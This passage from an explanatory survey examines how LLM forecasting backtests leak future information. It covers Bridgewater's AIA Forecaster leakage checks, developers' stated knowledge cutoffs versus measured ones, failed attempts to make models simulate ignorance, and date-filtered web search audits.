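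On MarketLiquid, the best mix gave about two-thirds of the weight to the market price and one-third to the system's forecast. It scored 0.106, against 0.111 for the price alone. This result is more useful to a trader than a tie with superforecasters, because it suggests the system found information the market had missed.

### A change of provider against the margin of victory

The report calls its two search providers "Search-A" and "Search-B". Both search the whole internet. Search-A mainly answers questions people type in ordinary language, while Search-B is designed for AI agents. The team tested each with agentic search and with a simpler method in which the model writes three queries at the start and can't send any more.

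Without search, the score on ForecastBench was 0.1230. Search-B lowered it to 0.1217 with the simple method of three fixed queries and to 0.1182 with agentic search. Search-A lowered it to 0.1174 and 0.1140, respectively. Search-A with fixed queries therefore did slightly better than Search-B with agentic search. The team guesses that this is because Search-A gives direct answers, while Search-B returns pages with a lot of irrelevant text.

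Under agentic search, changing the provider moved the score by 0.0042, which is more than the complete system's 0.0034 margin over the superforecasters. Someone who reproduced the rest of the system exactly but used a weaker search provider might therefore find that it scored worse than the superforecasters.

However, the headline score includes the supervisor and Platt scaling, while the provider comparison left both out. These later steps could widen the difference between providers, or shrink it if, for example, the supervisor's own searches recovered what the first ten had missed. Nobody outside Bridgewater can say what the complete system would score with Search-B. The comparison is a good reason to name the provider, because it shows that the choice can matter as much as the claimed margin, but it doesn't show that the complete system would have lost with Search-B.

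The search providers may not account for the whole 0.0042 difference. The report's text describes the best configuration as using Search-A together with an "internal corpus of high-quality news data", while its table lists only Search-A. If the Search-B runs lacked this corpus, the corpus explains some of the difference. Scores for what seems to be the same setup also vary within the report. The score for the version with agentic search but no supervisor or scaling is 0.1140 in the table, about 0.1144 in the text and 0.1159 in the section on leakage. This spread of 0.0019 is more than half the margin over the superforecasters.

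Metaculus ran otherwise similar bots with different search providers over three seasons of live tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that no provider had a significant or consistent advantage, although bots that used several research sources tended to score higher. Search-A's lead may have been specific to Bridgewater's questions, or tournament scores may be too noisy for a difference of a few thousandths to show.

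### The leakage checks

Bridgewater's team looked for leaks more thoroughly than most. It found that search providers often ignored the date filter and returned the current version of a page. When the team asked about a company's shares with a cutoff of July 21, 2024, the provider returned a July 2025 price from a live display on a financial website. A search about a chess player's rating returned the result of a tournament held six months after the cutoff. The team blocked some of the worst pages.

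The team then had a language model judge whether each response contained information from after the forecast date, and published the judge's full prompt. Staff checked 502 responses by hand and found leaks in 25. The judge had flagged 16 of those, along with 65 clean responses. From this the team estimated that about 1.65% of all search results contained leaks.

That estimate is probably too low. The judge flagged 5% of the full set of 4,411 responses but 16% of the hand-checked sample. Flagged responses were therefore overrepresented in the sample, which makes the judge look better at catching leaks than it was. Of the 421 hand-checked responses that the judge had not flagged, nine (2.1%) contained leaks. At that rate, the 4,175 unflagged responses in the full set would contain about 89 leaks, whereas the team estimated 26. The total share of responses with leaks would then be about 3%,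 nearly twice the published figure, though nine cases are a small basis for any estimate.

The team's main defence is that leaks hardly affected the score. Removing every flagged response changed it from 0.1159 to 0.1161. In a harsher test, the team replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five flags, and the score rose to 0.1166. The report gives this change as 0.55%, while the lead over the superforecasters is about 3%. Both tests correct only for leaks that the judge caught, and the harsher one doesn't change a question with fewer than five flags, even if a single leak was decisive. The tests make it unlikely that leaks explain most of the system's skill, but they are weaker support for a lead of only 0.0034.

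The model also affects how much leaks. When the team replaced o3 with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the score on MarketLiquid was 0.1076, better than the market's 0.1106. The team then found that 17% of the model's searches had returned information from after the forecast date, affecting 57% of the benchmark, and called the result a "mirage". It is unclear from the report whether the 17% counts everything the judge flagged, much of which would be false alarms, or only confirmed leaks. The case shows that a leakage rate measured with one model can't be assumed to hold for another that writes different queries.

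Memorised outcomes are less of a concern. The report gives o3's cutoff as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another, but both dates come before the earliest test questions.

### What outsiders have to work with

More than a year after publication, Bridgewater doesn't appear to have released MarketLiquid, the system's code, or its forecasts. In early December 2026, the firm's research page listed several later projects but no downloads of these materials. The page still described the system as the first to "verifiably match" expert forecasters, but with the added qualification that this was true at the time of launch.

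ForecastBench's questions are public, so an outsider can check what the system was asked on that benchmark. Recomputing the system's score would also require its 498 forecasts. The Bridgewater team likewise reports that it couldn't make a paired comparison with the benchmark's best earlier language model, because ForecastBench hadn't published that model's individual forecasts.

Other researchers have approximated the forecaster. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, built an "AIA-style" system with five agents, stored evidence instead of live search, a median in place of the searching supervisor, and a much milder final correction. Wang says the original's full prompts, model choices, search stack and calibration details weren't all available, and makes no claim about the original's performance. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) also rebuilt the forecaster from its published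 description, with a frozen archive in place of the provider's search. The description is therefore good enough to copy the design, but a copy's score can't confirm or refute Bridgewater's result.

In a later paper from the group, Yuan and colleagues name Perplexity as the search provider, GPT-5.1 as the forecasting model and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the model they trained to make related forecasts consistent. They test on public ForecastBench questions. An outsider could at least buy the same services, though Perplexity's results for a given query may have changed since the test. These details don't reveal which providers Search-A and Search-B were.

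### A dataset made with private software

Lightning Rod Labs, a company that trains forecasting models, keeps a different part of the process private, namely its software for generating questions. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used this software to turn news from July 2024 to January 2026 into 8,041 yes/no questions, with 7,076 for training and 965 for testing.

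The model in this study receives each question with summaries of news articles published before the forecast date, and it can't search for anything more. In one example, it has to predict on December 3, 2025 whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a ceasefire before March, using ten summaries of reports about the peace talks. The base model was GPT-OSS-120B, which found so many leaks in Bridgewater's test. It couldn't search for leaks here, but the summaries could still contain them.

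The study compared five scoring rules as training rewards. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.1861 on the test questions, and training with the Brier score as the reward lowered this to 0.1648. About 28.5% of the test questions resolved Yes, so always predicting that rate would have scored 0.204.

The paper includes the forecasting instructions, the main training settings and two complete examples with their news summaries, but its description of the data gives no way to download the 8,041 questions. Releasing them would make the test easy to repeat, since the model is public and each question includes its evidence. Outsiders would still need the original articles to check how the software chose and summarised them. In the second example, about whether India and Russia would announce a payment system that bypasses the SWIFT banking network, one summary includes a note that the article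 does not mention such a bypass. The software evidently tailored that summary to the question, so it had partly judged the evidence before the model saw it.

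## Knowledge cutoffs: what developers state and what tests find

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, first answered that there was no public record of a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. It gave the November date only after Paleka and colleagues added a line giving its cutoff as November. They caution that the date may have been a guess. Even so, the reversal shows that a model's denial is weak evidence that it lacks the information.

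Backtests need a date after which the model has no information about events. According to Paleka and colleagues, developers instead publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may become unreliable.

### What developers publish

Developers train a model on a huge collection of text (*pretraining*), then train it further on selected examples and human ratings (*post-training*). A stated cutoff may cover the data used in both stages or only in pretraining.

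OpenAI publishes one date per model and doesn't define it. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a "knowledge cutoff" of April 30, 2026, and its *Compare models* page gives May 18, 2026 for the company's newest top model. Neither entry states whether post-training data also end on that date.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published two cutoff dates for many of its models. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* page defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and lists a "training data cutoff" separately. For Fable 5.1, both are June 2026. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the reliable cutoff and July 2025 as the training data cutoff.

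Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5's training data. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* lists public internet data up to February 2025, and gives no date for data from third parties and labelling services. That other data may account for the five-month difference. Forecasting researchers need the July date, but the "Knowledge cutoff" column in Anthropic's comparison table shows February.

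The two dates are harder to find for the newest models. Anthropic lists June 2026 for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and refers readers to its Transparency Hub for both cutoffs. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of the last three of these models in the hub's October 2026 edition but gives no dates.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) collected stated cutoffs from many developers. It lists January 2025 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and August 2024 for Google's open Gemma 3 models. It found no stated cutoff for three DeepSeek models or for Z.ai's GLM-4.5, all from Chinese developers.

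When a developer states no cutoff, researchers may use different dates. Pęzik and colleagues found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek-V3.1, and their own test indicated that its knowledge ended in July 2024. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) treats March 2025 as the same model's documented cutoff. Questions from the eight months in between would count as safe from leakage only under the earlier date.

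### How later information gets in

Paleka and colleagues point out that a model's stated cutoff may cover only its pretraining data, and that human ratings collected later can contain small amounts of newer information.

The *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives a model, can also contain news. In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the prompt for Claude Opus 5, which has a stated cutoff of May 2026. The prompt describes how Anthropic suspended access to two other models on June 12 to comply with US export controls and restored it on July 1, and states that these events came after the training data cutoff. Willison has also noted that Anthropic leaves important parts of its prompts unpublished.

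Researchers can mostly avoid this problem by using the API, the service through which programmers call a model. Anthropic says that it adds instructions on its chat site but not through the API. A forecast made on the chat site may therefore be based on newer information than the same model's forecast through the API.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was updating GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, without renaming it. OpenAI's model list includes dated names, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", which each identify one fixed version, as well as undated names and names ending in "latest". GPT-6 Astra's default version has no date in its name, so if a paper reports only "gpt-6-astra", readers can't tell whether a later run used the same model. An update may not add any knowledge of events, but outsiders can't tell from the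 name whether it did.

### Testing models with dated questions

The *effective cutoff* is the date up to which a model shows knowledge of events in tests. It can vary by topic and differ from the stated cutoff.

To estimate a model's knowledge cutoff, Pęzik and colleagues used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. They kept 1,713, about seven a week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. A typical question asks who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. A language model grades each of the tested model's answers from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions. An algorithm then orders the grades by event date and looks for abrupt changes in the average.

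| Model | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | None found | October 2023 | July 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

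Models are often wrong about their own cutoffs. GPT-OSS-120B gave a date almost three years before the stated one.

Claude Sonnet 4's average grade was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops may reflect separate phases of training. But their results show a drop in February 2023 for at least 13 models from nine developers, and it seems unlikely that so many companies ended a training phase in the same month. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the models may share a source of web data that contains less material from then on.

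Lucky guesses and grading errors add noise to the results. Some questions are easy to guess, such as which of two players won a tennis semi-final. The grading model might also accept a wrong answer, such as "still alive as of 2025" for a question about when the boxer George Foreman died. For one model that Pęzik and colleagues examined closely, 7.9% of answers about events after the cutoff received full marks, which was too few to hide the drop.

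Refusals are a bigger problem for forecasting research because the test can't distinguish a model that lacks information from one that has it but doesn't give it. The test instructs models to write "I don't know" when they don't know, and GPT-4o refused 99% of questions about events after October 2023. But the same version gave the date of the Biden–Xi meeting once it was told that its cutoff was later.

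The test also finds only where most of a model's knowledge ends, so the model may still know about later events that a backtest asks it to forecast. GPT-OSS-120B's average fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, and the remaining 0.19 could be lucky guesses or scattered knowledge of later events. Using September 2023 as the model's cutoff would admit about ten months of questions from a period that OpenAI says the training data cover. An earlier effective cutoff is therefore not a safe replacement for the stated one.

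### Guessing from the date alone

Dated questions show memory only if a model does better on them than it could by guessing. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) measured how accurate guessing can be. They asked models whether US economic growth in a given quarter between 2000 and 2024 had been above or below 2%, with no information except the date. For comparison, they used small models trained only on text from before a fixed date, so many of the outcomes were not in their training data.

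They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter as more likely to be strong than a randomly chosen weak one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Models that could not have seen most of the outcomes scored as high as 0.64, apparently because they associated certain dates and eras with growth, so a score of 0.6 on such a test does not prove that a model remembers the outcomes.

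Six of seven modern models clearly beat a comparison model that could not have learned the outcomes, but none clearly beat a small model whose training data extended past all of the outcomes. The test covered too few quarters to show whether the modern models had memorized individual quarters or only which years were good.

The study also found that cutoffs can differ by type of document. OLMo-2 is an open model whose training text anyone can search. Arunkumar and colleagues searched it for exact passages from the statements and minutes of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, and found that this material ended on November 2, 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff. Searching the training text is more direct than questioning the model, but few developers make that text available.

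### Comparing versions of the same document

The term "effective cutoff" comes from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which uses it in a narrower sense. In that paper, a model's effective cutoff for a given source, such as Wikipedia, is the date of the version that the model matches best.

One test measured a model's *perplexity* on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. Perplexity is low when a model predicts the next word well, which suggests that the text resembles its training data. After discarding the most extreme values, the test averaged the rest by month and took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff.

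For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, the lowest point was March 2020, the month its creators copied Wikipedia. The open model RedPajama matched Wikipedia versions from 2019, although its training data included a 2023 copy. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Web archives contain many old copies of the same articles, and software for removing duplicates misses copies that differ slightly.

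This method helps show whether a model will give outdated answers, but it is less useful for backtests, because a model can match 2019 versions best even if its training data includes text about events in 2023. It also requires the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which many commercial services don't provide for text the user supplies.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied the earlier method to 13 models with known cutoffs and found that its estimates were off by 2.71 years on average. The paper's own method gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "In 2021 there", and checks whether "was" or "is" is more likely to come next. It estimates the cutoff as the first year in which present and future forms become more likely than past ones. These estimates were off by about 10 months on average, which is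 still too imprecise for deciding whether to admit a question from a particular month.

They also tried prompting the models to assume a different date. The models stated the requested year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their verb tenses matched it only 1.7% of the time. A prompt can thus change the date a model states while leaving what it learned in training almost unchanged.

### Looking for leakage in the scores

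Another approach is to look for a drop in forecasting accuracy after the stated cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this common check can mislead. They scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so the models should not have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the human crowd.

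The likely reason is that a model legitimately knows more about the background to events soon after its cutoff. Before the cutoff, the observed score therefore mixes two unknowns:

observed Brier score = score without leakage − improvement from leakage.

An observed score of 0.15 could come from a model that would score 0.15 without leaks, or from one that would score 0.20 without them and improved by 0.05 because of them. Testing on more questions doesn't help, because both cases would produce the same data. Zhang and Stadie prove that telling them apart requires evidence from outside the backtest, such as a comparison model without leaks or a cutoff known precisely enough to look for a sudden jump in scores. A jump would point to leaks because memorised outcomes should stop at the cutoff, while background knowledge should fade gradually.

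They tested this by deliberately leaking outcomes into training data. Two copies of an open Qwen model were trained further on the same amount of text. One was trained on news-style articles that stated the outcomes of forecasting questions, and the other on the same articles with the outcomes removed. The first copy's Brier score improved by about 0.01 on questions with one such article and by 0.063 on questions with 64. On questions without any articles, there was no real difference.

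Even partial memory of an outcome has a large effect on the score. If a leak moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the true outcome, the remaining error is 1 − *w* times as large. The Brier score squares the error, so it falls to (1 − *w*)² of its value without the leak. For example, a forecast of 60% for an event that happens scores 0.16. If a vague memory moves that forecast halfway to 100%, the forecast becomes 80% and the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.04.

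Zhang and Stadie then looked for jumps in commercial models. They compared GPT-5.5's backtest with live forecasts from related OpenAI models and found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's stated cutoff of December 2025. This is good evidence of leakage, though only 60 questions fell before the cutoff. When they compared GPT-5.5 with models from other companies, the jump was 0.034 and not significant. Subtracting the jump from GPT-5.5's score would also be a poor correction, because in the planted test the jump was about twice the true average gain.

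Three other models, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.6, showed no significant leakage at their own cutoffs. But in most of these comparisons, the smallest effect the test could detect was about 0.05 to 0.11. Bridgewater's lead over the superforecasters was 0.0034, so a result like this could not rule out leakage many times that size.

### Asking a model to forget

If a model could ignore what it knows, researchers could also test it on old questions, which would give them far more to use. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 resolved Metaculus questions. They sorted 201 questions as resolving before the earliest model cutoff and 276 as resolving after the latest. (These add up to 477, but their methods section gives 470.) They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023.

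If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups, but they still did better on the old questions. The instruction removed 48% of the difference in Brier scores, reducing it from about 0.13 to about 0.07, judging by the paper's averages.

The instruction removed 91% of the difference on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data contains so much about elections and wars. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed little. Models trained to reason had larger remaining differences than the others (0.086 against 0.064), although 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no visible reference to later events. Checking the reasoning for such references is therefore not enough to rule out the influence of later knowledge.

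Li and colleagues considered whether the newer questions were harder. Early forecasts by the Metaculus crowd scored 0.232 on the old questions and 0.243 on the new ones, a much smaller difference. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, which has an earlier cutoff, scored 0.204. On later questions that neither model should have known about, they scored about the same.

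Some of the 52% may still have other causes. A model that fully followed the instruction would be forecasting 2025 from the start of 2023, which is harder than forecasting 2023 from the same point. The crowd didn't have this difficulty because it forecast each question soon after it opened. The sorting also had at least one error with the opposite effect, which would make the measured difference too small. It counted an Israel–Lebanon ceasefire by January 1, 2025, as an unknown event, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a listed cutoff of January 2025, cited a November 2024 report in its reasoning.

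*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) gives a model the same economic statistics twice, each time with the same instruction to ignore everything after an early date. The prompts differ only in the date given as today's, which is the date of the statistics in one and far in the future in the other. A model that followed the instruction should give similar forecasts both times, but none of the tested models did. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) also found suggestive evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used later figures when estimating past economic data, even when told not to. The case against simulated ignorance therefore doesn't depend on the exact figure of 52%.

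### Three rules for admitting questions

Prompts can't remove knowledge from a model, so a backtest has to leave out questions whose answers may have been in the model's training data. A test can set an *admission date* for each model, as OracleProto does, and accept only questions with later forecast dates. A comparison of two models uses the later of their admission dates for both.

The simplest rule for selecting questions uses the developer's stated cutoff. It allows the most questions, but the stated date may cover only part of the training. A second rule adds a margin after that date, and Paleka and colleagues consider a few months prudent. The strictest rule uses the release date, since a model cannot have trained on text written after its release. Eliseev and Seleznev prefer this rule because they find the term "cutoff" too vague. It is safe as long as the developer doesn't change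 the model later. Outsiders can verify this for downloadable models, but not for models offered through an API under undated names.

The choice of rule can determine which questions two models share. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives January 2026 for both of the model's cutoffs and June 9, 2026 for its release. GPT-6 Astra has a stated cutoff of April 30, and LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026) dates its introduction to September 3.

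| Rule | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Shared questions start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated cutoff | February 1 | May 1 | May 1 |
| Stated cutoff plus three months | May 1 | August 1 | August 1 |
| Release date | June 9 | September 3 | September 3 |

A question with a forecast date of May 20 counts only under the first rule, one from August 10 counts under the first two, and one from September 20 counts under all three. For a backtest run in early December 2026, the strictest rule would shorten the shared period from seven months to three, leaving only questions that resolved within about three months of the forecast date.

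Adding a margin to a model's reliable cutoff doesn't always exclude questions from the period its training data cover. Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable cutoff is February 2025, so a three-month margin would admit questions from June 2025 onward, although its training data run to July. Adding the margin to the training data cutoff would avoid this. Using the release date, which Anthropic's *Claude 4.5 Haiku* page gives as October 15, 2025, would be safer still.

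A margin can also be needlessly strict. Fable 5.1 has a June 2026 cutoff and came out on September 1, so a three-month margin would exclude questions from September, when the model was already public. Any margin should therefore end no later than the release date.

Even under the strictest rule, one model can have more recent training data than another. For a question from September 20, Fable 5's training data end almost eight months earlier and GPT-6 Astra's less than five. If GPT-6 Astra forecasts better without search, the only reason may be its more recent background knowledge. That knowledge is an advantage to someone choosing a model today, but it is not evidence that the model reasons better about the future.

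## Searching the past with date filters

Even if a model's training data end before the forecast date, a web search during the backtest can still show it the outcome. Most backtests rely on a date filter to prevent this. The leaks described so far, such as the 2022 article with text about Israel and Iran from 2024, were individual cases that people happened to notice. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common such leaks are.

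### An audit of two search engines

The team took 393 Metaculus tournament questions that resolved from 2021 to 2025. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question. The team ran them on Google, using the "before:" operator to ask for pages from before the day the question opened, and downloaded about 100 pages per question, 38,879 in all. It repeated the audit with DuckDuckGo's date-range filter, which gave usable results for 389 questions, 34,454 pages in all.

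GPT-OSS-120B then judged every page, using only the most relevant passages of long ones. It had the question, the opening date and the correct answer, and checked for anything that was not public before that date. It scored what it found from 0 to 4. The prompt explains the scale with an invented question, asked in January 2021, about whether countries X and Y will both ratify a treaty by 2024.

| Score | Meaning | Example from the prompt |
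|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing later, or nothing relevant | A "Copyright 2024" notice |
| 1 | On topic but no help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group in 2024 |
| 2 | Weak hint | X joined a related initiative in 2023 |
| 3 | Strong hint, or part of the answer | X's parliament introduced a ratification bill in 2023 |
| 4 | Reveals the answer | The official registry states that Y is not eligible to ratify |

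To check the judge, two people scored 134 pages on the same scale and settled their differences by discussion. The judge's score matched theirs on 76.1% of pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same score because neither helps a forecaster. The weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge gave 23 pages the top score, and the two people gave 18 of those the same score and the other five a 3.

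This agreement may be somewhat overstated, because the team tested the prompt on the same 134 pages while improving it. Rare false alarms also matter more than the agreement figures suggest, because the main results count questions with at least one bad page among about 100. The judge gave a 3 to one of the 68 pages that people had scored 0 or 1. If it made that mistake at the same rate on all pages, most questions would have at least one false alarm. One case is not enough to estimate the rate, but it makes the results for scores of 3 and above less certain than those for a score of 4. The judge did not give a 4 to any of the 87 pages that people had scored 2 or lower.

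| Share of questions with at least one page scored | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or higher | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or higher | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

DuckDuckGo's results revealed more answers than Google's, even though the team collected fewer pages per question from DuckDuckGo (about 89, compared with 99). A system that reads only 10 or 15 pages would come across a revealing page less often than these figures suggest, unless the search engine ranks such pages near the top.

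About a third of the pages from each engine contained some later information, including harmless details such as copyright notices. On Google the share was about 46% for questions that opened in 2021 or 2022, 34.5% for 2023 and 26.6% for 2025. (The set had no questions from 2024.) The share is probably higher for older questions because older pages have had more time to change. If so, the same backtest will leak more the later someone runs it.

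The team released its questions, queries, web addresses and the dates of the audit. The list of released material doesn't include the text of the pages, so anyone who visits the same addresses may find that the pages have changed again.

### How much the leaks improved the forecasts

El Lahib and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 yes/no questions that opened in 2025, after the model's cutoff. They chose questions for which Google had returned at least one page that revealed the answer, and varied which pages the model saw.

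| Pages given to the model | Average number | Mean Brier score | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Score 0 with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

The paper's abstract gives the main result as a score of 0.10 with leaked pages and 0.24 with clean ones. With clean pages, the model scored barely better than it would have by always answering 50%, and no better than it did without search.

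Some forecasts were badly wrong even when a page revealed the answer. The median score of 0.014 corresponds to an error of about 12 percentage points, so a minority of much larger errors must have raised the mean to 0.129. The judge may have misread some pages. The forecasting prompt may also have led the model to dismiss reports that the event had already happened, because it stated that the conditions for a Yes "have not yet been satisfied" and that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. The team thinks the score improved with more pages because pages scored 3 helped confirm what the others reported.

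The difference of about 0.13 comes from questions chosen because the answer had leaked, and the model saw the leaked pages without the clean ones that would normally surround them. It therefore doesn't estimate how much leakage inflates a typical backtest. If scores improved that much on 41% of a backtest's questions and not at all on the rest, the average improvement would be about 0.055, still larger than the 0.03 gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the human crowd.

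The study also used the same model as judge and forecaster, as the team acknowledges. Because the judge had the answer, it could misread a page in a way that happened to fit the outcome and give it a 4. The forecaster might misread the page in the same way and appear to benefit from a leak. Using a judge from another developer would reduce this risk.

### How later information gets past the filter

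The most obvious explanation is that websites update old pages. For a question opened in November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024, Google returned a database of missile launches. The database first appeared in 2017, but its publisher had kept adding launches through 2023. Tao and colleagues give the example of a game preview that a sports website later rewrites as a report of the result, while the page keeps its early date.

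Later information can also appear on the page around an unchanged article. For the same missile question, Google returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing from after the cutoff, but a box of related articles beside it answered the question by mentioning a launch in December 2023. Extracting only the main article, rather than saving the whole page, would avoid this leak.

Some pages carry the wrong date. One question from November 2021 was whether another country would join NATO before 2024. One page was marked as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. Checking the search engine's date against the date on the page would not have excluded it. Paleka and colleagues found a similar case when they searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo, with results limited to January through September 2024. A page dated January 14 highlighted the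 group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

A page can also reveal an answer by what it leaves out. One question, asked in October 2021, was whether there would be a war between the United States and Iran by 2024. Google returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025 that didn't mention a war, so a model could infer that the answer was No. Such evidence can score at most 3 on the scale, since even a thorough timeline might omit something. A simple check of the page's web address, which contains "2025/06", would have caught it.

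Databases have a related problem when their publishers revise old figures. Paleka and colleagues mention Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer show the original numbers. Murphy limited the system's data tools to observations from before the forecast date, but warns that the figures may still not be the ones people saw at the time.

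Date filters can also drop undated pages, even ones that anyone could have read on the forecast date, as Tao and colleagues point out. A backtest can therefore give a model too much information on one question and too little on another. Tao and colleagues also reran their own searches after the questions had resolved, and for up to 92% of them the results nearly stated the outcome.

### Old pages in today's order

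Even a perfect date filter would not prevent another kind of leak, called *ranking leakage*. A search engine asked for pages from 2018 still selects and orders them with today's software, which reflects what people have since found important.

Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. Pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although the institute became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. One of the top results explained how the Electoral College works, which would have been an odd result for that search before rioters stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

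Suppose a model in a backtest must forecast, as of December 2018, whether a new virus will spread from China within two years. If it searches for news about Chinese cities and keeps finding a virology institute near the top of the results, it may raise its estimate, even though nothing on those pages is false or from after that date.

A content filter can't fix this problem because it checks each page for facts from after the forecast date, and a page about the institute from 2017 contains none. The search engine reveals later information by returning that page instead of thousands of others. Deleting pages also doesn't restore the ones that a search in 2018 would have returned.

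Storing the pages in advance helps only if the ranking is also free of later information. According to FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, date-limited Google searches leak later information through the choice of results, updated articles and the short previews under each link. The company collects 10,000 to 20,000 pages per question ahead of time. But El Lahib and colleagues note that its earlier benchmark, *Bench to the Future*, still used live Google searches to rank the stored pages, and that its creators acknowledged the possible bias. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with an older language model or a simple count of matching words that gives more weight to rare ones, though either could make the search results much worse.

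Nobody has measured how much ranking leakage improves forecasts. Paleka and colleagues present their examples as strong hypotheses because they can't show what Google would have returned in 2018. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest controlled test, which used search over fixed collections of tables and texts. The search system adjusts its ranking according to what it retrieved for other queries. The test compared a version that could use only earlier queries with one that could also use later ones, keeping the documents and the query the same.

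Access to later queries raised recall, the share of relevant items among the first 100 results, by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points across 12 settings. With earlier queries alone, the adjustment under test made the results worse than no adjustment, and access to later queries masked between a third and a half of that loss. The experiment shows that freezing the documents is not enough to keep out later information, but it involved neither web search nor forecasting, so it can't show how large the effect on a Brier score would be.

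### Three leakage rates that look alike

Three teams have published similar figures for the leaks left in their backtests: 1.65% for Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, 1.5% for Murphy's system and 1.37% for OracleProto. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| | AIA Forecaster | Murphy's system | OracleProto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks counted | About 73 of 4,411 search responses (estimate) | 21 of 1,377 search results | 137 of 10,000 search results |
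| Definition of a leak | Signs that the model had learned the outcome | Information from after the forecast date | Facts about events after the cutoff, but not schedules or predictions |
| Filters already applied | Date filter | Date filter and content filter | Date filter and content filter |
| Judge | Language model, with people checking 502 responses | Language model, without a human check | Language model, with people checking 1,137 results |

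The judge in *AIA Forecaster* was given the model's reasoning and the correct answer after the forecast was complete. Its prompt introduced the case as "a very confident prediction that turned out to be correct". The report's text describes a search for any knowledge from after the cutoff, but the prompt tells the judge to look for clear evidence that the model had information about the actual outcome. The judge could therefore fail to flag many pages that the other two teams would count as leaks. The human check also suggested a higher rate, about 3%, though the leaks Bridgewater found barely changed the score.

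After a language model had filtered Murphy's search results, a second model, from a different developer, reviewed all 2,272 of them, including those the filter had removed. It flagged 341, or 15%. The filter had removed 320 of these, but also 577 results that the second model considered clean. Murphy's rate of 1.5% is the share of flagged results among those the filter kept.

Before any content filtering, the comparison would therefore be between Murphy's 15% and Bridgewater's 1.65%. It would be no fairer, because the definitions differ and a single response from Bridgewater's search provider could summarise several pages.

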